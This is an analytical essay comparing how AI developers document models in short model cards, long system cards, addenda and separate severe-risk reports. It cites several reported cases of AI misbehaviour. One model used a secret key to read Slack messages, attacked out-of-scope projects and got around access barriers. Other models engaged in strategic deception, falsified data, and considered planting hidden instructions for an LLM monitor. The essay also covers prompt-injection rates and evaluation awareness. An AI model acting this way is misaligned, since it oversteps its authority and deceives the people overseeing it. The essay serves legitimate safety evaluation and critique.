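The best argument for short cards is that people can read them. Staff at a small company can read eight pages before choosing a model, but few of them would read the 319 pages of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5. Short cards also make it practical to document minor models. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers a cheaper relative of Grok 4 and came out a month after the Grok 4 card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) applies the Gemini template to a model for robots and opens with the same fields as the Gemini 3.1 Pro card of February 2026. If every such model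 needed a report of several hundred pages, developers would probably leave many undocumented.

Short cards are also easier to update, at least in principle. Google states that it may update its cards, for example to add new evaluations. But its index lists only one date per card, which can be well after first publication if the card has been updated. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists 27 June 2025, more than two months after the card first appeared. A reader who wants to see what Google had disclosed on the day of a release needs an archived copy.

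Google also saves effort by filling some fields with references to older cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the card for a fast, cheap model from August 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses and the approach to safety evaluation. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* in turn refers them to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card. This is reasonable for policies that have not changed, but readers have to open three cards to find them.

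Relying on inherited safety results is riskier when the model itself has changed. Google built Gemini Robotics ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash and discloses this in a field on the model card, but safety results for the original do not automatically apply to the new version. Kevin Bankston, who works on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, raised this concern when Google said it would publish its fuller safety reports only once per model family. Fortune reported his warning that models adapted for a purpose such as coding can behave very differently from the model they came from.

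Critics also worry that a short form can hide thin testing. A developer that reports only "red teaming" (having people attack the model to find weaknesses) could mean an afternoon's work or several months of it. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google reports that specialists outside the development team did this work and found no egregious concerns. The card doesn't give the number of specialists, how long they worked or how many attacks they tried.

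The criticism is fair, but the cards' short length only partly explains the lack of detail. xAI fitted more than twenty absolute scores into seven pages, many of them on public tests that other companies can run. Google's content-safety table would need only two more columns, for the failure rate and the number of prompts, and would still fit on the same page.

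## Long system cards and what "system" adds

A short model card describes a trained model, but most people use the model as part of a product. Other software in the product may check their request, give the model extra instructions, apply stricter rules to children or block an unsuitable answer. A system card covers these protections as well as the model. System cards are long partly because developers often have to run tests both with and without the protections. Results without them show what could happen if someone got past them, while results with them are closer to what users experience.

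Sometimes two products differ only in their safeguards, as with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Safeguards can also interfere with harmless work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) pointed out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap, although the tasks did not involve hacking. paddo also noticed that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model, which takes over when a safeguard stops Fable from answering. Testing Fable's underlying model alone would not have revealed this weakness.

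In its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI measured the effect of one safeguard, a confirmation policy that tells the model when it must get the user's approval before acting. Users get this policy by default. OpenAI gave Astra and several older models office tasks in email, messaging, sales and other applications, both with and without the policy. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and many opportunities to cause damage.

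| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut the overall rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, by more than half. It made little difference to Astra's rate, which was already fairly low. Sol's overall rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it. The smaller figure is more useful to a customer deciding whether to upgrade.

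### Inside the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI publishes the Astra card as a web page that would fill roughly a hundred printed pages. It opens with seven main findings, most of them good news about resistance to attacks, alignment and sensitive conversations. But OpenAI also lists Astra's "Critical" hacking ability among these findings, and admits that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

After a short section on training data, OpenAI describes how it handled Astra before release. Its safety framework requires safeguards even for internal use of a model this good at hacking. OpenAI had already tightened its controls after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which earlier models behaved in seriously misaligned ways while working on difficult hacking problems. For Astra, it encrypted the model's saved copies, limited access to them, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can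 stop a job. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and OpenAI restricted its use for an initial period before making it more widely available as a coding agent.

A model card has no obvious field for this information, which concerns what happened before there was a product. It still matters to policymakers, because a model that can break into computers could do damage inside the company that built it. OpenAI gives no figures in this section, so readers can't tell how long the restricted period lasted or how often anyone had to stop a job.

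The content-safety section shows why it matters which protections were on during a test. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult conversations, modelled on real ones, without the protections outside the model. It ran the tests for users under 18 with the age protections on. Some of these are in the model, which OpenAI trained to refuse romantic roleplay when it knows or predicts that a user is a minor. Others are in the product, such as reminders to take a break and tools for parents. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the under-18 tests, including self-harm and eating disorders. Because the two setups differ, comparing the under-18 scores with the general ones does not show which group is safer.

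The card's length is most useful when OpenAI reports several measurements of the same risk, such as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In OpenAI's automated tests, the defence rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

An attacker can usually try more than once, however. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

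$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.21% and 15 attempts, this comes to about 3.1%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran 1,810 of its own attacks on a version of Astra with safeguards on. It estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of attacks differ, and real attempts are not independent, so the figures don't have to match. But a company that lets Astra read thousands of emails from strangers would be unwise to rely on the 99.79% figure alone.

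OpenAI's largest alignment test used 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor rated the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 or above, and Sol 73 times.

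These rates are low, at 0.063% and 0.135% of tasks, but Astra's would still mean about 630 serious flags in a million tasks. OpenAI describes some of the flagged cases. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI also reports that flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common.

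There are two reasons to be cautious about the improvement. First, a model might behave better when it suspects a test, and Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Second, the flags come from an automated monitor, so part of the drop could come from behaviour that the monitor missed.

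In the severe-risk assessment, OpenAI rates Astra High in biology and chemistry, one level below its cybersecurity rating, and below High in AI self-improvement. One biology test shows how safeguards inside a model make its abilities harder to measure. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign, but it refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.00%. OpenAI bases its rating on the higher figure, cautiously assuming that Astra could have answered the questions it refused. A card that gave only the raw score would have made the model look less capable than it may be.

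OpenAI states the limits of its evidence beside many of the results. It warns that the difficult conversations do not show how often Astra fails in ordinary use, and that the Codex simulation is better evidence about use by OpenAI's staff than by customers. It also treats its tests of dangerous capabilities as a lower bound, because better prompts or extra training could bring out more ability. Some of the reported failures are common. In a test that OpenAI built after training Astra, the model tried to get around warnings or access barriers in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. The situations were mostly low-stakes.

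### The newest Claude card

Anthropic released its system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews it section by section, as Mowshowitz had done for several earlier Claude cards. His section numbers show that Anthropic covers severe risks in section 2, right after training. OpenAI's Astra card doesn't cover them until section 10.

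The alignment assessment is section 6, and Mowshowitz gives it 19 of the 37 headings in his review. The assessment includes evidence on cheating during training, behaviour during a pilot period, honesty and attempts to escape from restricted environments. A field in a short card could state a conclusion about alignment, but this range of evidence would not fit in it.

Some of the evidence concerns whether Mythos 5.2 notices that it is being tested. For each conversation in an automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for signs of this awareness, and a judge scored those signs from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness appeared to affect something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 conversations reached that score, up from 35% for Mythos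 5.1.

cheema, who posted the analysis on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is, and readers need some idea of how much safer. The 43% figure gives them a reason to trust the audit less without telling them how much less.

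Anthropic also includes a section on model welfare, which covers whether the model has experiences or interests that matter morally. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, this assessment ran from page 144 to 182, according to *Section 5*, an online summary of it. At 39 pages, it is longer than most of the model cards in the previous section. Anthropic's motive was practical as well as moral, because it thought distress might lead a model to misbehave. The main finding, according to *Overview*, from the same website, was that Mythos Preview was probably the most psychologically settled model Anthropic had trained, with no strong welfare concerns. For Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz found that the welfare assessment "contained few surprises".

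### A system card of a few pages

A system card can also be short. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers two image-generating models in a few pages, but it still describes the protections around them step by step. One check can refuse a request before it reaches the image generator. A separate safety model then examines the text and any uploaded images, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

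OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts that it had written to produce forbidden images. These are some of the results for the model called Sunburst:

| Type of content | Safe image | Blocked | Forbidden image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

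The last column contains the failure rates that Google left out of its Gemini 3 Pro card. The other columns let a reader estimate how much work the protections do. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced a forbidden image, then the share of forbidden images that the protections caught is

$$\frac{\text{blocked}}{\text{blocked} + \text{shown}}$$

This share is 99.4% for sexual content but only about 78% for wrongdoing. The true shares may be lower, because some blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures. The large difference still suggests that OpenAI has the most to improve on wrongdoing.

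The table omits the number of prompts in each category, which makes the perfect score on extremism hard to interpret. The older ChatGPT Images 2.0 failed 2.56% of the time in that category, which matches one failure in 39 prompts, and the other extremism percentages also fit a set of that size. If the set was that small, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. OpenAI discloses that none of the differences between the new and old models in the last column is statistically significant.

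This card is short, but it includes an assessment of severe risks. OpenAI asked the image models questions about biology and hacking, had them draw their working and answers, and graded the answers in the pictures. Neither model reached the High threshold in either area.

### Are long cards too long?

Critics complain that important findings get lost in hundreds of pages. After Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, taejavu objected in *Critique of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that only seven of the card's 244 pages explain why the model was too dangerous to release. The critique adds that those pages never mention a "fuzzer", a common tool that finds software flaws by feeding programs unusual inputs.

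Neither point proves much, because the other pages cover subjects such as alignment and welfare that other readers want, and an analysis can lack one technical word without being shallow. The critique's more persuasive objection is that the seven pages contain no baseline for comparison and no independent reproduction of the results. That is a complaint about weak evidence, which cutting the other 237 pages would not fix.

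Developers can add summaries for busy readers. Anthropic opens its cards with an executive summary, and OpenAI published Astra's seven main findings as a separate page. Outsiders write summaries too, such as *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, which promises general readers "303 pages in 21 minutes".

The opening list that summarizes OpenAI's findings leaves out an important one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects that were not part of the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI reports this in the alignment section. In the opening list, it reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized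 scope". Both statements can be true, but a policymaker who read only the list would not learn about the attacks.

Repetition is a separate problem. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the training section of the 5.2 card and earlier versions. When he reviewed the 319-page Fable 5 card in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he skipped much of what had not changed since "very similar documents" for three previous models. He could do this because he had read the earlier cards, but someone new to Claude cards needs the repeated explanations and would otherwise have to collect them from several documents. Repeating the same tests also lets readers compare results, as with the rise in test awareness from 35% to 43%. A list of changed sections at the front would help both new and returning readers.

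The most serious objection is that developers grade their own models. In the 5.2 card, Anthropic reports that teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have changed its mind. Unless a pass mark is set in advance, the verdict depends on the developer's judgment, however detailed the report.

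Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had also not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In its earlier card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had supported a similar decision by reporting that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in its pace of development. Days before Mowshowitz's review, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. An estimate this close to a doubling could support either decision, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome.

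Alignment is harder still to grade. Anthropic argued in April 2026 that its assessment would probably have detected it if Mythos Preview were coherently misaligned, that is, if it consistently pursued goals its developers did not intend. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, questioned how reliable such assessments are. It did not consider the issue critical yet because it thought models at that level were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Unreliable assessments would matter much more for a model that could cause one.

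Sections by outside testers are the best available reply, because they can include results that a developer would prefer not to have, such as UK AISI's finding about Astra. Testers can also say how little their own results prove. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it warned that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra so often recognized the tests and the testing period was short.

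Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning for only two of them. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI decided what Apollo could read, and a longer system card would not have given Apollo more access.

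## Separate reports on severe risks

In a long system card, the assessment of severe risks is one chapter among many. Some developers publish it separately, as a framework report.

Google has a practical reason to publish separate reports, because its model cards are short. The Gemini 3 Pro card is eight pages long, while Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has 25 pages on five areas of severe risk alone. On its frontier safety web page, Google DeepMind directs readers to these reports for full results and to its model cards for summaries. When Meta announced its own series of reports, it promised to explain why it decided to release its models. A table in a card can show that a model stayed below a threshold, but it has little room for the developer's reasoning. EU rules also require developers to prepare Model Reports for regulators, which a later section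 covers.

A framework report is an argument in several steps. The developer describes how someone could cause a disaster with a model's help, then sets the capability level at which this becomes a serious concern. It tests the model, allows for errors in the tests, and decides whether the model has reached that level. It then describes the safeguards. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the weakest step.

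### Cybersecurity in the Gemini 3 Pro report

In Google's threat scenario for cybersecurity, an AI model might make major attacks cheaper for skilled teams that can already carry them out. To estimate how much cheaper, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware and espionage by governments. It divided each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's final goal. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate.

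Google doesn't print a formula, but the reasoning amounts to a weighted average. If phase $i$ costs $c_i$ and AI saves a fraction $s_i$ of that cost, the saving on the whole attack is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{7} s_i c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{7} c_i}$$

A model that is very good at a phase making up 5% of an attack's cost can save the attacker at most 5%, while modest help with a more expensive phase could save much more. Google doesn't publish the experts' estimates, so readers can't do this calculation.

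The capability threshold is a Critical Capability Level called Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google gives no amount of money or number of victims that would count as severe. A model meets the lower alert threshold if it might reach the critical level before Google next assesses the risk. Google doesn't say what score would meet the alert threshold, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had already met it by solving 6 of 12 hard challenges.

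Those challenges come from a set of 50 that Google DeepMind developed with an unnamed partner. They test four skills: finding information about a target, building hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden. Each hard challenge isolates one difficult task, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Google expected this set to become too easy for models, so it worked with the same partner on 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. In one of these, a model might have to scout a network, break in, map what it finds, and then break in again.

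According to its model card, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the older challenges but none of the newer ones from start to finish. In two of the 11, it found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts and counted both as solved because they judged that the model could probably have solved them without the shortcut. Counting them was the cautious choice because it made the model look more dangerous.

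The scoring rule is cautious too. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 75 attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 53% chance of getting credit under this rule. The score of 11 therefore doesn't mean that Gemini 3 Pro can solve these challenges reliably, but attackers can often try repeatedly too.

The rise from 6 to 11 is harder to interpret. Google let Gemini 3 Pro take more steps per attempt and gave it extra tools, including web search, so some of the improvement may come from these changes, as Google warns. Google also lists a larger number of attempts among the new model's advantages, but the appendix gives 75 attempts per challenge for Gemini 3 Pro and 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

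Google then applies a safety margin for uncertainty in its scenarios and tests. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model accordingly and chooses safeguards to match. It doesn't say how large the margin is for cybersecurity, such as how many of the 13 new challenges a model could solve before getting this label. Google's experts judged that Gemini 3 Pro had met the alert threshold but not reached the critical level, and Google considered the model acceptable to release.

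This verdict is the weakest step because Google reports only complete successes on the new challenges, even though it says AI can make attacks cheaper by automating only part of the work. A model that always finished three stages of a four-stage attack and left the last to a human expert would also score 0 out of 13, but it could save that expert a great deal of time. Google calls the results on the new challenges preliminary and hopes to publish more details later. Outside testers offer some support for the verdict. They found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at certain well-defined tasks but still had more difficulty with hard ones.

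Because Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold, Google kept safeguards in place. These are meant to stop the model from giving concrete help with an attack, while letting it analyse publicly known flaws or explain textbook material. Google DeepMind believes that these measures "substantially reduce the risk posed", but it gives no figures for how often they work. The verdict doesn't depend on such figures, because Google judged the model to be below the critical level anyway, though they would matter a lot if that judgment were wrong.

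### What only the longer document discloses

For severe risks, the Gemini 3 Pro model card reproduces the results table from the framework report and links to that report. The table below compares the two documents on several subjects.

| Subject | Model card | Framework report |
|---|---|---|
| Critical levels | Names | Definitions and the reasoning behind them |
| Hacking tests | Scores | Scores, number of attempts, tools and the two shortcuts |
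| Version tested | Not specified | An earlier version for the weapons, misalignment and outside tests |
| Manipulation | No significant increase in effectiveness over earlier models | A study of 610 people, and a finding that the model tried manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Outside tests for severe risks | None reported | Findings in all five areas |
| Awareness of being tested | Not covered | Excerpts from the model's written reasoning |
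| Readability of that reasoning | Not covered | Understandable in 99.98% of the transcripts checked |

Some of the findings missing from the model card would matter to customers. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro "exhibits a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind accepted that users might encounter deception in rare situations when the model acts on their behalf, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model is not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. The card's row on misalignment contains only the scores for those two abilities. A company planning to let Gemini 3 Pro work unsupervised would probably read the card first, and would learn nothing from it about the model's tendency to deceive.

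The excerpts from Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning also include information a score can't convey. In one stealth test, the reasoning included the possibility that the model's reviewer was another language model that it could manipulate with hidden instructions. In other transcripts, the model identified its environment as artificial. Google looked for cases where the model deliberately did badly because it had detected that it was being tested, and found none.

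In August 2025, Google was unsure whether Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the longer document, Google DeepMind reports that further analysis showed it had not. Gemini 3 Pro didn't even meet the alert threshold that Deep Think had met, although it did better on one set of biology questions and about equally well on another about virology. Google had revised its framework in the meantime to put more weight on likely real-world harm and less on capability alone. The two models' cards list a weapons alert for Deep Think and none for Gemini 3 Pro, without this explanation.

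The framework report is also incomplete. Google's severe-risk result for Deep Think mode appears only in the Google DeepMind card, so a specialist who read only the longer framework report would miss it.

### Which Gemini models have a report

Google has published framework reports for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. For Gemini 2.5, it put the severe-risk assessment in the technical report and model cards, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, it relied on the Gemini 3 Pro report. After Google updated its framework in April 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report.

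Google DeepMind gave the newer report a different name, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It makes the same kind of argument at much greater length, with far more attention to safeguards. Besides testing resistance to jailbreaks, Google checks which harmful requests the safeguards cover. Results from these tests were missing for Gemini 3 Pro. Google also lists the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control, which gives critics something specific to dispute.

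Google assessed Argon under a different version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new Tracked Capability Levels call for assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but still below the critical level. These levels help with a weakness in the older approach, where a model close to a critical level could get the same "not reached" result as a model far below it.

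Cybersecurity is also more complicated for Argon because users don't all get the same safeguards. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google first offered the model to selected security professionals through its Fairwind Program. Google covers the program in the Argon report. Tests of safeguards are good evidence about the public product, but the safety of access without guardrails depends on how well Google chooses and supervises the people who get it.

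*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a blog post published on the day of Argon's general release, also described Google's approach to the model's safety. Fifteen days later, Google announced Carbon, which *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) promoted as the company's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities. The Argon report could be a useful starting point for assessing Carbon, but it can't show that Carbon is below a critical level for hacking. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google said its policy was to assess a later version again if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Carbon appears to meet that condition.

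### Anthropic's reports on safeguards, sabotage and overall risk

Anthropic includes severe-risk tests in its system cards but has also published separate reports for several purposes. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its policy required these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out.

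Anthropic put the test results for Opus 4 in the system card, so its separate ASL-3 report concentrates on the safeguards, which Google covered only briefly for Gemini 3 Pro. AI filters check users' requests and the model's answers for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around the filters. Limits on data leaving Anthropic's computers make it harder for a thief to copy the model.

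Anthropic's sabotage risk reports cover the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions, for example by hiding flaws in code it writes for them. Anthropic published a pilot report in October 2025 about the models it had in use that summer, mainly Opus 4. No single test could establish how large the risk was, so Anthropic combined several arguments. It had found no sign that the models consistently pursued dangerous goals, it doubted that they could hide such goals well, and it expected its monitoring to catch many attempts at sabotage. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, though not with all the reasoning. Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

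Later that month, Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for a risk report every three to six months. At a launch, the developer has to decide whether to release one model. In a periodic report, it can assess all the models it is running, including any that only its staff use, along with the current safeguards and whatever has gone wrong since the last report. It can also change its mind about a model that is already public, which a launch report offers no natural occasion to do.

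Periodic reports are inconvenient for customers because models don't come out on the same schedule. Anyone who wants to know about a new model has to read its system card alongside a risk report that may be several months old, and work out which conclusions still apply. A pointer to the relevant risk report, like the one in the Fable 5.1 card, makes this easier.

### Meta's combined report

Meta put nearly everything in one document, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (28 April 2026), which has more than 150 pages about the model behind its Meta AI assistant. About 55 pages assess severe risks under Meta's safety framework. The report then covers resistance to attacks, the model's behaviour, and ordinary content safety, all of which another developer might put in a system card.

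Meta's argument for release also differs from Google's because it depends on safeguards working. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro was below its critical levels without counting safeguards. Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the unprotected model "high risk" in this area. It then added safeguards and judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", which its framework allows.

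Meta's capability tests include questions about steps that could delay an attacker. On the chemical threat questions, Muse Spark scored 66.7 and the best of three unnamed open models 53.3. On the biological ones, Muse Spark scored 50.0 and the best open model 56.3. The biological result suggests that attackers could get comparable help elsewhere, but Meta didn't use this as a reason to lower its rating.

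The deployed system refused 98.0% of requests in a biology test and 99.4% in a test about chemical agents. But in its chapter on attacks, Meta reports that an automated attacker that adapted its approach over several messages got forbidden content from Muse Spark in 44.6% of cases, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6% for GPT-5.4. This test covered many kinds of forbidden content and used the model without the rest of the Meta AI product, so 44.6% is not the failure rate for weapons requests. The result still shows that high refusal rates alone aren't enough evidence that safeguards work, and this is easier to notice when both results are in one document.

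The same is true of Muse Spark's awareness of being tested, which Apollo Research found at the highest rate it had seen in any model. Meta found signs that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Meta acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone can't rule this out.

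Meta published Muse Spark on 8 April, according to AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), an evaluation of Meta's summary of the training data. Meta based its launch decision on evidence in the safety report, but the public could use the model for 20 days before the report came out with the full argument.

Meta also wrote a separate report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, for a high-compute mode that uses several AI agents together. Meta tested the mode in all three areas of its framework and placed it at the same risk levels as Muse Spark. The next point release also got a full report, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026). Meta again found that the model reached the "high risk" level before safeguards.

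### Should severe risks have their own document?

The main argument for a separate report is that a conclusion about severe risks needs more explanation than a short card can hold. Without the longer Gemini 3 Pro document, nobody outside Google could have noticed that the company's threat scenario includes partial automation but its newest test results don't. Separate reports also let specialists compare how a developer assessed the same risk in successive reports without searching through hundreds of pages on other subjects.

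This argument is weaker for developers that already publish long system cards. OpenAI had room in its GPT-6 Astra card to explain how it treated refusals in a biology test. Meta's combined report also has room for a detailed case about severe risks, and readers can check that case against the attack results in the same document. Combining the material makes the report longer, but a reader interested only in severe risks can go straight to that chapter.

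Splitting the evidence between two documents does the most harm when the shorter one omits bad news. Google could have added a column for outside testers' findings to the table in the Gemini 3 Pro card, with a few words about deception. A link to the full report helps, but a busy reader can't tell from the link that the report contains an important finding.

Separate reports also make it easy to cite an old assessment for a new model, which saves work and is sometimes justified. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro was substantially below the alert threshold for automating AI research, so a slightly better successor would probably be below it too. The same reasoning is much less convincing for cybersecurity, where Gemini 3 Pro had already met the alert threshold. Google designed that threshold as a warning that a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment, so a more capable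 successor needs new hacking tests even if the rest of the old report still applies.

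## Addenda, updates and appendices for smaller releases

In October 2026, OpenAI published at least four safety documents that build on older ones. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, a further addendum on Luna, and addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-Rosalind-6. Frontier developers release new versions so often that writing a complete card for each would take a lot of work, and much of each card would repeat the previous one.

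An addendum compares a new release with a baseline, usually an earlier model with a full card. The developer tests whatever the release may have changed and refers readers to the baseline's card for everything else. Updates and appendices work the same way, except that an appendix sits at the end of the original card, so readers don't have to look for a separate document.

### When old results still hold

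Reporting by difference assumes that the new model is close enough to the baseline for earlier results to apply. Google DeepMind states a version of this assumption in its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which describes a "safety buffer" between its alert thresholds and its critical capability levels. If a model hasn't reached the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the critical level.

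Suppose that the last tested model has capability $c$, the alert threshold is $A$, the critical level is $C$, and models improve by $g$ before the next test. If $c < A$ and $g \le C - A$, then

$$c + g < A + (C - A) = C$$

The argument works as long as progress between tests is no larger than the buffer. Google's card has no numbers for the buffer or the expected progress, so outsiders can't check that condition. The argument also doesn't cover a model that has already passed the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had in cybersecurity.

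Developers can support the assumption by disclosing how they made the new model from the old one, since light extra training is less likely to create a dangerous skill than a new training run. They can also repeat some of the old tests on both models and investigate further if the scores differ, or show that the old model was so far below a threshold that a moderate change wouldn't matter much. Average benchmark scores are weaker evidence, because a model can improve a lot at one dangerous skill while its average barely changes.

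When Anthropic wrote its August 2025 addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, its policy required a full new assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant either an improvement equivalent to four times the computation, or six months of accumulated progress from further training and similar methods. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but ran some automated tests anyway. It has also used an addendum for a larger step. In June 2024, it covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an addendum to the Claude 3 model card, although the new model beat the strongest Claude 3 model on many benchmarks.

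### GPT-4o image generation: a new capability

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) accompanied the release of image generation in GPT-4o that March. The model could now create photorealistic images, transform users' own images, and include readable text in its output. OpenAI drew on its existing safety infrastructure and lessons from its earlier image and video products, and limited the addendum to the risks that image generation added.

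Reporting only what changed is fairly easy here, because the new part is easy to separate from the old. If GPT-4o's text generation stays the same, earlier tests of its text answers still apply. Those tests provide no evidence about fake photographs, so OpenAI had to assess that risk separately.

However, the size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline. Every forbidden picture is an added risk compared with GPT-4o without image generation, but only the risks from improvements such as greater realism and image editing are new compared with DALL·E 3, OpenAI's older image generator.

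### GPT-5.1: new scores for content safety only

GPT-5.1 was a point release of the models behind ChatGPT, with a conversational version called Instant and a reasoning version called Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (12 November 2025) describes the safeguards as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 card and gives new safety scores for both versions.

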